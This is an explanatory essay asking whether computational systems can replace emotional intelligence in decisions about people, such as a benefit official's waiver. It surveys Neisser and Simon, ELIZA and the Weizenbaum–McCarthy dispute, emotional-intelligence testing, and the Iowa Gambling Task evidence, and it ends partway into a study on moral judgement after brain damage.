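# Can computational intelligence substitute for emotional intelligence in decisions that affect people?

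## What does the question ask, and who first raised it?

Courts, benefit offices, employers and hospitals make many decisions that depend on what a person felt, intended or had been through. Computer systems now help with some of these decisions and make others on their own. Critics have long objected that a system which only processes information cannot make such decisions soundly, because it lacks the emotional understanding they require. Defenders reply that the quality of the decisions is what matters, or that a machine could gain that understanding in some other way. The two camps formed in the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists and computer scientists argued about programs far simpler than today's, and many of their arguments are still in use.

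### Terms and a test case

Computational intelligence here means a computer system's capacity to reach answers by processing information. The term covers scoring formulas, programs of if-then rules, and language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to produce text. Engineers also use the term for a narrower subfield. Cognitive intelligence is the reasoning, knowledge and problem-solving ability that IQ tests measure. Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, use, understand and manage emotions, in oneself and in others. This definition comes from a four-branch psychological model.

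Empathy has two parts, and a person can have one without the other. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels and why. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to, and in line with, what the other person feels. A con artist, for example, may be very good at recognizing a victim's fear without feeling any of it.

Judgement means deciding a case by weighing what matters in it when no rule settles the answer. Discretion is the authority, in a particular case, to depart from a rule or to choose among the options it allows. A clerk may judge well how a case should be decided but lack the discretion to decide it that way.

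In a hypothetical case, a woman receives a monthly benefit on condition that she reports her earnings by the last day of each month. Her brother dies, and she spends two weeks arranging the funeral and looking after their mother. Her report arrives eleven days late with one line of explanation. Under the rule, the office must stop the benefit and reclaim the payment it has already made. An official may waive the rule for good reason, but nobody has written down what the good reasons are.

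The official has to decide whether the death explains the lateness, what losing the money now would do to the claimant, and how a waiver would look to others who reported on time despite hardships of their own. The official can settle some of this with arithmetic and records, but much of it depends on understanding what the past few weeks were like for her.

Whether a computer system could take an official's place depends on what "substitute" means, and people who argue about it often mean different things by the word.

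In one sense, a system substitutes for emotional intelligence if it waives or enforces a rule in the same cases as a good official would. Anyone with enough case files and an agreed standard of good decisions can check this without looking inside the system.

A stricter meaning is that the system decides on the same grounds as a person would. The official waives the repayment because she understands how the death affected the claimant. A program might waive it because, in ten thousand old files, letters containing the word "funeral" usually ended in a waiver. The two agree about this claimant, but they could reach different decisions about a daughter who writes only that she has been "sorting out Dad's flat", or about a man who mentions the funeral of a neighbour he barely knew. The grounds therefore matter in practice because they affect how unusual cases are decided. Some people also think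 that the grounds matter in themselves, and that a claimant has a right to a decision that takes account of her situation for the right reasons.

The remaining meaning concerns standing, or whether the system is an appropriate party to make the decision at all. An official who refuses the waiver can explain herself to the claimant and answer to a superior, and she may be troubled by her decision. Someone could accept that a program decides as she does, for reasons as good as hers, and still deny that a program should forgive or enforce a public debt. A record of accurate decisions would not answer that objection.

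### Neisser's challenge and Simon's reply

The dispute began in the psychology of thinking. In the early 1960s, researchers were writing programs that solved logic problems and played chess, and some of them presented these programs as theories of how people think. Ulric Neisser, an American psychologist, objected in his 1963 article "The Imitation of Man by Machine". He named three features of human thought that he found in no existing or planned program. First, human thinking is part of a process of growth and development. Second, it begins in close association with emotions and feelings, and never entirely loses that connection. Third, almost everything a person does, including thinking, serves several motives at once.

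Neisser's list describes how people think. A machine without these features might think differently and still decide as well as people do. The later argument about decisions depends on the further claim that such a machine would decide badly, and much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can justify that claim.

Herbert Simon gave the fullest early reply in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had written several of the programs at issue. He quoted Neisser's three points and conceded that they correctly identified large differences between people and existing programs. He then set out to show that an information-processing theory could accommodate two of them, emotion and multiple motives. He left the third, growth and development, for another paper.

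Simon started from a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time, and assumed that a hierarchy of goals controls it. To walk to a distant block, such a system runs a routine for walking one block, then one for crossing an intersection, and repeats the pair until it arrives. Each routine serves the one above it in the hierarchy. A routine stops when it has reached its goal, done well enough, run out of time, or failed a set number of times.

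Simon argued that a system like this need not be single-minded, even though it looks that way. It can queue its goals, as a person does when finishing a task before eating. A single goal can also include many conditions. His example is a gentleman who wants to dine in a dinner jacket, with a knife and fork, on roast beef that he has obtained legally and cooked. Chess programs of the period already weighed the protection of pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move before choosing a move. If programs still seemed narrow compared with people, Simon attributed this largely to the limited content of the criteria that programmers had given them, rather than to a missing basic mechanism.

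To account for emotion, Simon added an interrupt system to the design, because a queue cannot handle matters too urgent to wait. The system needed a process that would keep watch more or less continuously during the main work and could set that work aside when something urgent turned up. He listed three sources of interruption: sudden or intense events in the surroundings, bodily needs such as hunger, and associations in memory of the kind that arouse anxiety. He argued that what people ordinarily call emotional behaviour is closely connected with the working of this system, and in his conclusion he identified the interruption mechanism with emotion.

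Simon acknowledged that this covers less than the word "emotion" normally does. In his account, an interruption replaces the current goals with new ones, arouses the autonomic nervous system (which governs heartbeat, sweating and the like), and produces a feeling. He dealt with the replacement of goals and largely ignored the other two effects, assuming that the feeling results from the bodily arousal. In a footnote he granted that the theory probably did not explain intense aesthetic emotion, such as a listener's response to music. He also said that he was studying human behaviour, not assessing what computers could do.

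The theory fits one stage of the official's work on the late report well. She is clearing a pile of files when the line about the funeral makes her set the routine aside and reread the letter. A program can do something similar if it scans each letter for signs of a death and removes the file from automatic processing. The theory is less help with the next stage, when somebody must decide how much the death should count against the deadline. In Simon's scheme, that weight would be one of the conditions attached to the goal, and a programmer or a learning process would have to supply it.

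Simon also thought that dealings with other people are so emotional because people are the most active and consequential part of anyone's surroundings, and so cause the most interruptions. As people grow up, they learn to notice more social cues, which makes encounters more emotional, but they also learn to predict what others will do and to respond well, which makes encounters less emotional. In Simon's example, an experienced salesman finds customers less stressful as he gets better at predicting them. If this is right, an official with twenty years' service may be less moved by the letter than a new recruit and may also handle it better, which is a problem for the view that the strength of the feeling is what makes the decision good.

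Simon's closing claim, that theories of this kind could "readily" take on the features Neisser had listed, was a forecast. The working example he cited was EPAM, a model of rote learning that detected when the apparatus moved on to a new syllable and switched to processing it, which is a much simpler interruption than a bereavement. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later placed Simon in a line of theorists for whom emotions arise from interruptions and from conflicts among a person's many goals, and they built their own theory in that tradition.

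### ELIZA, Colby and Weizenbaum

While Simon was theorizing about emotion, two men were writing programs that talked to people about their troubles. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began work in 1964 on ELIZA, which many people regard as the first chatbot. It picked out key words in what the user typed and turned the sentence into a question or a prompt. Berry notes in *The Limits of Computation* that this took relatively little code. ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated therapists who follow Carl Rogers and mostly reflect the patient's own words back.

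Weizenbaum did not intend to treat anybody. Ranisch and Meier (2026) note in *The Potential Harms of AI Psychotherapy* that he later called the script a parody. He had chosen this style of therapy because the program could hold such a conversation without any knowledge of the real world. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) questions part of this later account. The title of Weizenbaum's 1966 paper presents ELIZA as a program for studying communication between people and machines, and a manuscript he signed supports that description. This suggests that the caricature of a therapist was incidental to the research.

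People's response to ELIZA disturbed Weizenbaum. *Can A.I. Treat Mental Illness* (2023) retells the story that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could be alone with the program. He came to believe that short exchanges with a simple machine could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". But his evidence was anecdotal, and as Ranisch and Meier point out, he never rigorously tested ELIZA's effects on patients.

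Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist and a friend of Weizenbaum's, drew the opposite lesson. Colby had worked in a large state mental hospital where, according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month. *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966), published in the same year as ELIZA, announced a program that could conduct a therapeutic dialogue. Colby and his colleagues imagined a system that would handle "several hundred patients an hour". They did not expect it to replace the human therapist, who would help to design and run it and would become more efficient because he no longer had to see patients one at a time.

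Colby judged the project by whether talking to such a device could benefit a person with a mental disorder. He thought the need for care would always exceed the supply of therapists, and it would be immoral to pass up a technology that might help. Decades later he still said that a program need only deliver the right "simulated conversational goods". Critics of Weizenbaum supported this view by pointing out that cars and aeroplanes get people to their destinations without imitating legs or wings, a comparison Ranisch and Meier also report. In the terms of the benefit case, Colby wanted something close to the same decision and accepted different grounds for it.

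Weizenbaum answered at length in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), with Colby as one of his main cautionary examples. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) describes it as a book about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. Two of Weizenbaum's objections are easy to confuse. The first is that since nobody yet had a way to make computers wise, nobody ought yet to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This objection would lapse if somebody found a way. The second is that a computer should never take over a human function involving "interpersonal respect, understanding and love". He applied this objection, which no advance in engineering would remove, to psychotherapy, while granting that chatbot therapists were technically feasible.

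He set out his reasons more briefly in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to a hostile review. Repeating a point from the book, he wrote that he could see no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. He also thought it wrong to argue from present ignorance that computers could never do a thing. But he argued that a computer would acquire its knowledge of the world through a different history from a person's, so in a certain range of human affairs its intelligence would always be "alien", however powerful it became. His objection is to the basis on which a computer would decide, and it leaves open that an alien intelligence might still arrive at the right answer.

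Weizenbaum objected to machine therapy itself because of what it would do to the patient. Surgeons, he said, have to treat the body in front of them as an object while they cut, and after years of this many come to see all people that way, including themselves. He thought a patient whose therapist is a machine would also learn to see himself as an object. He could not see how anything with that effect could be called a cure, and he compared it with prefrontal lobotomy, which "cures" certain disorders while harming the patient in other ways. In the benefit office, the same worry is that a claimant who learns that no person read her letter has been harmed even if the money comes back. Whether people do react this way has to be tested by observation, and Weizenbaum offered only the analogy with surgeons and his own conviction, not data.

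### McCarthy's answer

The hostile reviewer was John McCarthy of Stanford, who had given artificial intelligence its name and who titled his review "An Unreasonable Book". In an early draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made his position hard to determine. The exchange was bad-tempered, and much of it concerned the Defense Department and academic politics. But two days after Weizenbaum's rejoinder, McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, addressed the claim most relevant here, that a computer's different experience prevents it from understanding people. He disagreed because people who are deaf, mute and blind have had a very different experience of the world, yet develop views of it surprisingly like everyone else's.

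The example of a deaf-blind person shows that a large difference in experience need not prevent understanding, so Weizenbaum has to say which differences do. But a deaf-blind person has a human body, grows up among people who care for her, and has felt fear and loss herself. If those are what make it possible to understand grief, the example doesn't show that a computer could understand it.

McCarthy thought work on a computer psychotherapist, such as Colby's project, was premature until scientists understood mental processes better, and he knew of no program that he would support. But he rejected the idea that anyone had already proved such work wrong in principle. He proposed questions for a public debate at MIT, including whether it is impossible for a computer to understand humans, and whether it is immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, assuming the usual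 medical precautions for testing its efficacy and side effects. Listing these separately kept the issue of understanding apart from the issue of permission. Weizenbaum's critics accused him of conflating the two.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers reduced the case against substitution to a few lines, but they supplied the parts, and some present-day judges repeat it in much the same form. Set out in order, it runs:

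1. Sound decisions about people require an understanding of what they feel and what matters to them.
2. That understanding requires emotional capacities.
3. Computational systems lack these capacities.
4. Therefore computational systems cannot make sound decisions about people.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and the words keep the same meaning throughout. The phrase most likely to shift in meaning is "emotional capacities". If it refers to a mechanism that redirects attention when something important happens, then Simon described how to build one, and premise 3 is false or soon will be. If it refers to felt emotion, Simon's mechanism does not refute premise 3, because he left feeling out. But then the critic has to defend a more demanding version of premise 2 and explain why understanding a bereaved claimant requires the capacity to feel grief, when a thorough knowledge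 of what grief does to people might be enough.

Neisser's observations support premise 3 for the programs of his day. They also lend some support to premise 2, but only as a description of how humans come to understand people. Simon disputed premise 3, at least as a permanent truth about machines. McCarthy's counter-example challenges premise 2, since it suggests that a mind can come to understand people in an unusual way. Colby's position challenges premise 1. If a program helped the patient, he did not much mind whether it had understood anything, and an official who shared this attitude would say that a correct waiver is a sound decision however it was reached. A strict believer in rules would also reject premise 1, but on the grounds that the office should treat every late report alike and that the claimant's feelings have no bearing on what she owes.

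Weizenbaum is the hardest to classify. He accepted premise 1, and his remarks about an alien intelligence amount to a version of premises 2 and 3 in which computers lack a human life, of which emotion is only one part. But he also thought that some functions should be left to people no matter what machines become able to do. Refuting all three premises would have shown him that a computer could decide the claimant's case soundly, but he could still have objected to letting it do so.

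## Is emotional intelligence a different ability from cognitive intelligence?

According to premise 2 of the argument, understanding people takes emotional capacities. Psychologists have studied such capacities as emotional intelligence since 1990, and for most of that time they have disagreed about whether it differs from cognitive intelligence. If emotional intelligence is ordinary reasoning applied to feelings, a machine that reasons well should be able to acquire it, but if it is a separate ability, a machine could be strong in one and have none of the other.

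### The four-branch model

The American psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced the concept of emotional intelligence in 1990. They defined it as the ability to keep track of one's own and others' feelings, tell them apart, and use that information to guide thought and action (quoted in Brackett, 2016). In 1997 they divided the ability into four branches, ordered from the most basic skills to the most complex.

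The first branch is perceiving emotions in faces, voices, language and one's own body. In a typical task, the test-taker rates how much contempt a photographed face shows, from none to extreme. The second is using emotions to help thinking. Here the test-taker might choose which mood would be most useful for checking a set of accounts. Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016) argue in *The ability model of emotional intelligence* that people often do detailed work better when they are sad, while happiness helps creativity.

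Understanding emotions, the third branch, means knowing what causes them, how they blend and how one turns into another. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gives a sample question in which an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The fourth branch is managing one's own and other people's emotions. In another example from the paper, a colleague who is losing his job starts to cry ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The options include listening until he calms down, at the risk of being late, and telling him that the meeting is too important to miss.

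The benefit official uses several of these skills when she handles the late report. She notices distress in one line of text, works out how two weeks of funeral arrangements affect a person's ability to keep up with paperwork, and words her reply so that it does not make things worse.

Mayer and colleagues had once expected each of the four branches of emotional intelligence to correspond to a distinct mental ability. The test results available by 2016 did not support this, and they gave no strong evidence of a separate ability for using emotions. That year Mayer and colleagues kept the branches to describe the problems that emotional intelligence deals with, but left open how many abilities people use to solve them. They also classed emotional intelligence as a "hot" intelligence, one that deals with matters of personal importance such as acceptance by others, in contrast to "cool" ones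 such as mathematical ability. "Hot" refers to the subject matter, and their definition still centers on the ability to "reason validly with emotions and with emotion-related information".

To illustrate this reasoning, Mayer and colleagues, the leading theorists of emotional intelligence, borrowed a scheme from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Suppose someone wonders whether a friend is sad. She sees that his mouth is turned down, he moves slowly, he is gloomy about the future, and he has just lost a relationship. She knows, for instance, that a downturned mouth can express sadness and that loss tends to cause it. The evidence all points the same way, so her best guess is that he is sad. Mayer and colleagues suggest that breaking problems down like this may help people program artificial intelligence to solve them.

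### Mixed models

Daniel Goleman's bestseller *Emotional Intelligence* (1995) gave the term a much wider meaning that included motivation, empathy and social skills. Psychologists call such accounts mixed models because they combine abilities with personality traits. Noba's *Emotional Intelligence* also lists a trait model, which treats emotional intelligence as part of personality. Both kinds of model usually rely on questionnaires in which people describe themselves.

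The choice of model makes a large difference to what researchers measure. Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017) pooled 142 sets of data on 36,268 people and compared measures of emotional intelligence with a general factor of personality, a single score extracted from the five main personality traits. Trait questionnaires correlated with this factor at .85 and ability tests at only .28, where 0 means that two scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. A high score on a trait questionnaire therefore mostly describes someone's personality. *Training Emotional Intelligence Online* reviews further criticisms of mixed models, including that they combine too many different things, rarely rest on a clear theory, and predict poorly.

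People's ratings of their own emotional intelligence are also a poor guide to their skill. When 3,000 adults in the United States and Canada took the latest ability test and rated their own emotional intelligence, the two scores correlated at −.07, which is practically zero. Mayer and colleagues explain such results by noting that people who do not know what good reasoning about emotions involves must judge their ability by something else, such as self-esteem or wishful thinking. An official's confidence that she reads people well is therefore very weak evidence that she does, and the same caution applies to claims about a machine that rely on its description of itself.

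### How test-makers decide which answer is correct

An ability test needs correct answers, and critics have long doubted that questions about feelings have them. *Putting 'Emotional Intelligences' in Their Place* lists this as one of the two main objections to the ability model. The other is that emotions may not be rational processes.

The best-known ability test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). Its creators first argued for scoring by general consensus, so that an answer earned more credit the more people chose it. They reasoned that emotional expressions and language had evolved, so most people should read them correctly. But under this method, a test-taker who notices something that most people miss loses marks. The creators then recommended scoring by expert consensus. If 81% of the experts picked an answer, a test-taker who picked it too received 0.81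 of a point. This still rewarded agreement with the majority, though the majority was better informed. Each expert worked alone, and questions on which the experts disagreed stayed in the test.

Two other scoring methods avoid counting votes. In target scoring, the correct answer is whatever the person in the situation reports feeling. This works only for some questions, and some people react in unusual ways. The other method takes the answers from a theory. The question about Alfonso relies on appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion follows from how a person evaluates an event, and that people feel relief when something unpleasant ends. The question about the crying colleague relies on a theory of conflict management, which specifies when it is best to accommodate, collaborate, compromise, compete or avoid. Anyone who rejects the theory will reject the answers, and even a good theory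 fits the facts imperfectly, so some sensible answers will be marked wrong. The right response to the colleague also depends partly on a value judgment about how much of their own work people should set aside for a friend in distress.

The revised test is scored by another method. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025), Mayer, Caruso, Salovey and five colleagues describe how a panel of eight psychologists scored 159 questions using manuals that summarized the research, with 12 to 22 pages for each branch. The panel discussed its disagreements before agreeing on a score, and discarded questions that had no clear answer. Mayer and his colleagues call this veridical scoring and consider it the closest to how established intelligence tests work. Three of them receive royalties from the test, and its publisher employs others and paid for the research.

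Veridical scoring makes the answers easier to defend by removing the questions on which informed people differ. Those are the questions that call for judgement, as when an official must decide how far a death in the family excuses a late form. A high score shows that someone can solve emotional problems that have an agreed solution, but it is weaker evidence of how they will handle a case without one. The test is also less precise at the top of the scale, where one would look for an exceptionally good official. The margin of error is about 15 points either way for a score of 130, and about 9 for a score of 85.

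### The evidence for a separate ability

Many researchers picture intelligence as a hierarchy with three levels. General intelligence is at the top, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Below it are eight to fifteen broad abilities, such as verbal comprehension and visual-spatial processing, and below those are narrow skills such as vocabulary. Researchers decide where an ability belongs by using statistics to find which test scores rise and fall together.

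The main evidence that emotional intelligence belongs on the middle level comes from *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (MacCann, Joseph and colleagues, 2014), which used data from 702 students who took a wide range of intelligence tests, including the MSCEIT. The analysis left out the MSCEIT's branch for using emotions, but scores on the other three branches clustered together as scores for a broad ability should. The researchers proposed ranking emotional intelligence alongside visual processing and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) repeated the analysis with different tests and 830 people, and again found a hierarchy of emotional abilities that fitted within existing models of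 intelligence.

An ability on the middle level is partly distinct from general intelligence and partly an expression of it. The largest estimate of the overlap comes from Olderbak and colleagues (2019), who combined 352 results from 15,333 people. Cognitive intelligence correlated at .43 with understanding emotions and at close to .20 with perceiving, using and managing them. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one score that the other can account for, which is about 18% for understanding and 4% for each of the other branches. A separate meta-analysis of 133 samples found a correlation of .19 between intelligence and recognizing emotions from nonverbal cues.

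A person with a high IQ is only slightly more likely than others to be good at reading faces, but noticeably more likely to be good at working out what someone feels and why. An official who has only a letter to judge from relies mainly on the second skill, which is the closest to general reasoning.

The parts of emotional intelligence are harder to separate from one another. A model with four related abilities, one for each branch, best fitted the scores from the revised MSCEIT's sample of 3,000. But understanding and managing emotions correlated at .91 after correction for measurement error, which makes them close to a single ability. Perceiving emotions correlated with the other branches at only .52 to .57, and the test's developers wonder whether the pictures require some extra visual skill. *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?* (2021) examined the Geneva Emotional Competence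 Test and concluded that only the score for regulating emotions had enough reliable content beyond general ability to be worth interpreting separately.

Edwin Locke, an American psychologist who studied motivation at work, rejected the concept in 2005, arguing that emotional intelligence is not a form of intelligence and that its supporters had defined it so broadly that the term had no intelligible meaning. The complaint about breadth applies mainly to mixed models. The claim that emotional intelligence is not a form of intelligence is harder to answer with correlations. People who do well on some emotional problems tend to do well on others, but specialized knowledge would produce the same pattern, just as people who know a lot about plants do well on every test of botany. Mayer and colleagues allow that emotional intelligence may be part of a broader ability to reason about people. In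 one of their studies, a test of reasoning about personality correlated at .69 with some aspects of emotional intelligence.

There is good evidence that emotional intelligence is partly distinct from cognitive intelligence in people, but it cannot show that the distinct part is beyond a computer. The correlations measure how abilities vary from one person to another, not what kind of mechanism each ability needs. Two skills may vary separately among people because people have different upbringings, interests and jobs, yet a single learning process could acquire both from the same texts. Even a perfect correlation in people would not guarantee that a machine with one skill had the other.

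Joseph and Newman (2010) combined earlier studies to see whether emotional intelligence helped to predict job performance after allowing for cognitive ability and personality. Higher scores on ability tests went with better performance in jobs that involve a lot of managing emotions, such as dealing with customers, but with slightly worse performance in jobs that involve little. The tests do not seem to measure personality under another name, since their correlations with the five main personality traits were all .25 or below. Deciding benefit claims is probably one of the emotionally demanding jobs. Still, job performance is not the same as sound decision-making, since an official might earn good ratings by being pleasant to claimants whose cases she decides badly.

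### Knowing a feeling and sharing it

Schlegel and colleagues mention that ability emotional intelligence is sometimes called cognitive empathy. The tests largely fit that description, because test-takers have to say what a person feels, why, and what would help, but not whether they themselves feel anything in response.

Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues (2009) found evidence that cognitive and affective empathy depend on different parts of the brain. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, had trouble with cognitive empathy, while patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, further to the side, had trouble with affective empathy. Because each group had a problem that the other largely lacked, the difference is unlikely to arise simply because one kind of empathy is harder than the other. However, the groups were small,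 and the researchers relied partly on questionnaires, which are open to the same doubts about self-description as mixed models.

This result helps the defenders of machines less than it first appears to. It suggests that an adult can lose much of the capacity to share feelings and still work out what others feel. But these patients had lived with ordinary feelings for years before their injuries, and they may have been using what they learned then. Showing that cognitive empathy can develop without affective empathy would require a mind that never had any affective empathy. McCarthy's example of the deaf-blind person has the same problem.

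Skill with emotions can also serve bad ends. Côté and colleagues (2011) ran two studies on knowledge of how to regulate emotions. In the first, people who cared more about being moral acted more generously in a game that set private gain against the good of the group, especially if they knew more about regulating emotions. In the second, people with a manipulative personality were more likely to mistreat others at work, again especially if they had more of this knowledge. The skill appears to make people better at pursuing whatever aims they already have. A benefit official who is good at sensing what claimants fear could use that skill to reassure them or to frighten them out of appealing.

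### The dilemma for the argument

A critic of machine decisions can read the "emotional capacities" in premise 2 in two ways.

On one reading, the capacities in question are the skills that the ability model describes. Premise 2 is then plausible, since understanding the bereaved claimant seems to require the ability to work out what she feels. But premise 3, that computers lack these capacities, can then be tested, and language models have already scored above the human average on several of the tests.

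The critic can reply that some of the skills involve the reasoner's own emotions. The 2016 list includes identifying feelings in one's own body, managing them, and generating an emotion in order to relate to another person's experience. A system without feelings cannot do these things, so the definition excludes it from part of the ability. But the tests do not measure whether the test-taker has feelings. In one question on the Geneva test, the boss has ignored the success of a big project and complained about neglected work, and "you" are very irritated. Test-takers get credit for choosing helpful thoughts, such as remembering the client's praise, over unhelpful ones, such as deciding that the boss is always unfair. They can choose well without being irritated, even if they have never felt irritation.

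The critic may also say, with support from Côté's findings, that an official needs to care what happens to the claimant as well as understand her. Many people would agree, but caring is a motive rather than an ability, and Mayer and colleagues deliberately treat motives as part of personality, separate from intelligence. An official could pass every test of emotional intelligence without caring at all, so the premise would need another kind of evidence, for officials as much as for machines.

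On the other reading, the capacities in premise 2 include feeling itself. This makes premise 3 much easier to defend, but the argument can no longer draw on the research on emotional intelligence, because the standard tests do not measure whether anyone feels anything. Feeling should matter most in the branch called using emotions to help thinking, which test-makers have had the most trouble measuring. The revised MSCEIT replaces it with "connecting emotions", which means matching emotions to bodily sensations, images and the like. The scores do show this as a distinguishable ability, but its reliability, or how well answers to its questions agree with one another, is only .56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with .70 to .75 for the other branches. A critic could fairly conclude that the tests miss what matters most, but that would not show that feeling is necessary for understanding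 people. To show that, the critic needs cases in which feeling is absent or impaired while reasoning remains intact, and evidence that the decisions get worse.

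## Do people need feelings to decide well about others?

Some people lose much of their emotional life to a brain injury but keep their intelligence. Antonio Damasio, a neurologist who studied such patients at the University of Iowa, argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that they decide badly because of this emotional loss.

### Elliot and the somatic marker hypothesis

One of Damasio's main examples was a man he called Elliot, who had lost the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides, along with some neighbouring tissue, because of a brain tumour. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006), a review of Damasio's work, describes how Elliot became unable to make decisions, especially personal and social ones. He could not plan ahead and tended to choose unsuitable friends, business partners and activities. Yet his memory, attention and flexibility of thought were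 normal or better, and he still knew how people are supposed to behave. Further tests showed that Elliot and similar patients had trouble expressing emotion and experiencing feelings, and Damasio concluded that this was why they made bad decisions.

In Damasio's explanation, considering an option sets off a bodily reaction, such as a tightening stomach, that past experience has tied to similar options. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex links the option to the reaction, and the brain treats the reaction as a mark for or against the option. Damasio called this a somatic marker, from the Greek word for body. Markers eliminate most options early and hold attention on the rest, and the person fully weighs the costs and benefits of only those. The person may or may not notice the reaction as a gut feeling. The brain can also save time by simulating the expected reaction without waiting for the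 body, a route Damasio called the "as-if" loop.

A benefit official who once stopped a family's payments and later heard they were evicted might feel uneasy about doing the same again before she has worked out why. Damasio thought that without such signals, a person in a complicated situation has too many possibilities to reason through, and will either deliberate endlessly or choose something others would dismiss at once.

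### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group tested the theory with a card game. The player receives a $2,000 loan in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. He does not know how long the game will last or what the decks contain. Every card wins money, and some also carry a loss. The first ten cards of each deck, which *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out, work as follows:

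| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350, totalling $1,250 | $1,000 − $1,250 = −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | $1,000 − $1,250 = −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50, totalling $250 | $500 − $250 = +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | $500 − $250 = +$250 |

Players lose an average of $25 a card on decks A and B and gain an average of $25 a card on C and D. At that rate, a player who drew only from the bad decks for the whole game would lose $2,500, more than his loan. But the bad decks look better at first. Deck B's first eight cards pay $100 each, which puts the player $800 ahead. The ninth also pays $100 but carries a $1,250 penalty, which leaves him $350 behind.

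In the first experiment, in 1994, 44 healthy volunteers gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with damage that included the ventromedial region preferred A and B to the end. A second experiment recorded skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Both groups reacted after winning or losing, but only the healthy players also began to react before they drew a card, and they reacted more strongly before drawing from a bad deck.

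In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues interrupted ten healthy players and six patients at intervals to ask what was going on in the game and how they felt about it. The healthy players started to choose better, and to sweat before risky draws, before they could say which decks were bad. About 30% of them never worked the game out but still played normally. Half the patients did work it out, yet they kept choosing badly. The researchers concluded that "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does", and that knowledge may not be enough without those biases.

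The patients' result is more useful to a critic of machine decisions, because it suggests that people rely on feeling to act on what they know. An official with the same impairment might correctly explain why the bereaved claimant deserves a waiver but still send her the demand for repayment.

### What the players knew

The claim about the healthy players depends on how thoroughly the experimenters tested what players knew, and Maia and McClelland (2004) tested this more thoroughly in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*. They gave the game to 40 undergraduates. Half answered the original open-ended questions. The other half rated each deck, estimated its average result, and named the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one. The two groups played about equally well, so the detailed questions do not seem to have taught anyone the game. In the second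 group, almost every player who was choosing well could also say which decks were better and support this with rough figures. Players identified the better decks in their answers more reliably than they chose them in the game.

Players who already know which decks are bad may sweat because of that knowledge, and the sweating need not guide their choices. The sweating may also reflect the size of the stakes. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues (2002), who rearranged the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks, but still preferred them.

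In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), the Iowa group (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues) replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not recorded skin conductance. They added that their theory requires only that emotional signals assist reasoning, whether or not the person is aware of them. Dunn and colleagues regard this as a retreat that makes the theory hard to distinguish from its rivals. Fernie and Tunney later measured knowledge and skin conductance in the same players and found that learning followed players' knowledge of the game but not differences in their bodily responses (*Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, 2013).

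Some patients drew from decks they knew were bad, which still needs explaining. Maia and McClelland suggest that these patients cannot drop a habit the game rewarded at the start. Fellows and Farah, whose work they cite, shuffled the cards so that the bad decks no longer began with a run of wins. Patients with the same kind of damage then played about as well as healthy people. If this explanation is right, the patients lack flexibility, and their blunted feelings may have little to do with how they play.

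A more direct test is to look at people whose bodies send weaker signals to the brain. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that disables the nerves behind automatic reactions such as sweating, played the game better than healthy volunteers. Patients with spinal cord injuries at the neck played normally. Defenders of the theory can reply that the body could still signal the brain by other routes, or that the "as-if" loop took over. Dunn and colleagues observe that such replies make the theory very difficult to disprove. They found reasonable evidence for Damasio's view of which brain regions take part in decisions, but judged that the theory as a whole needed more support to remain tenable. They also note that about a fifth of healthy adults play the game badly, presumably without ruining their lives as Elliot did, so the game may be a poor guide to everyday decisions.

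### Moral decisions after brain damage

The gambling task concerns the player's own money, whereas an official's decisions affect other people. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports a better test of such decisions. The researchers recruited six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides, 12 people with damage to brain areas less important for emotion, and 12 healthy people. The six patients had largely intact intelligence and still knew the usual social and moral rules. A clinician who did not know the purpose of the study rated their empathy, guilt and embarrassment from interviews and relatives' reports, and found that five of the six were severely impaired in all three.

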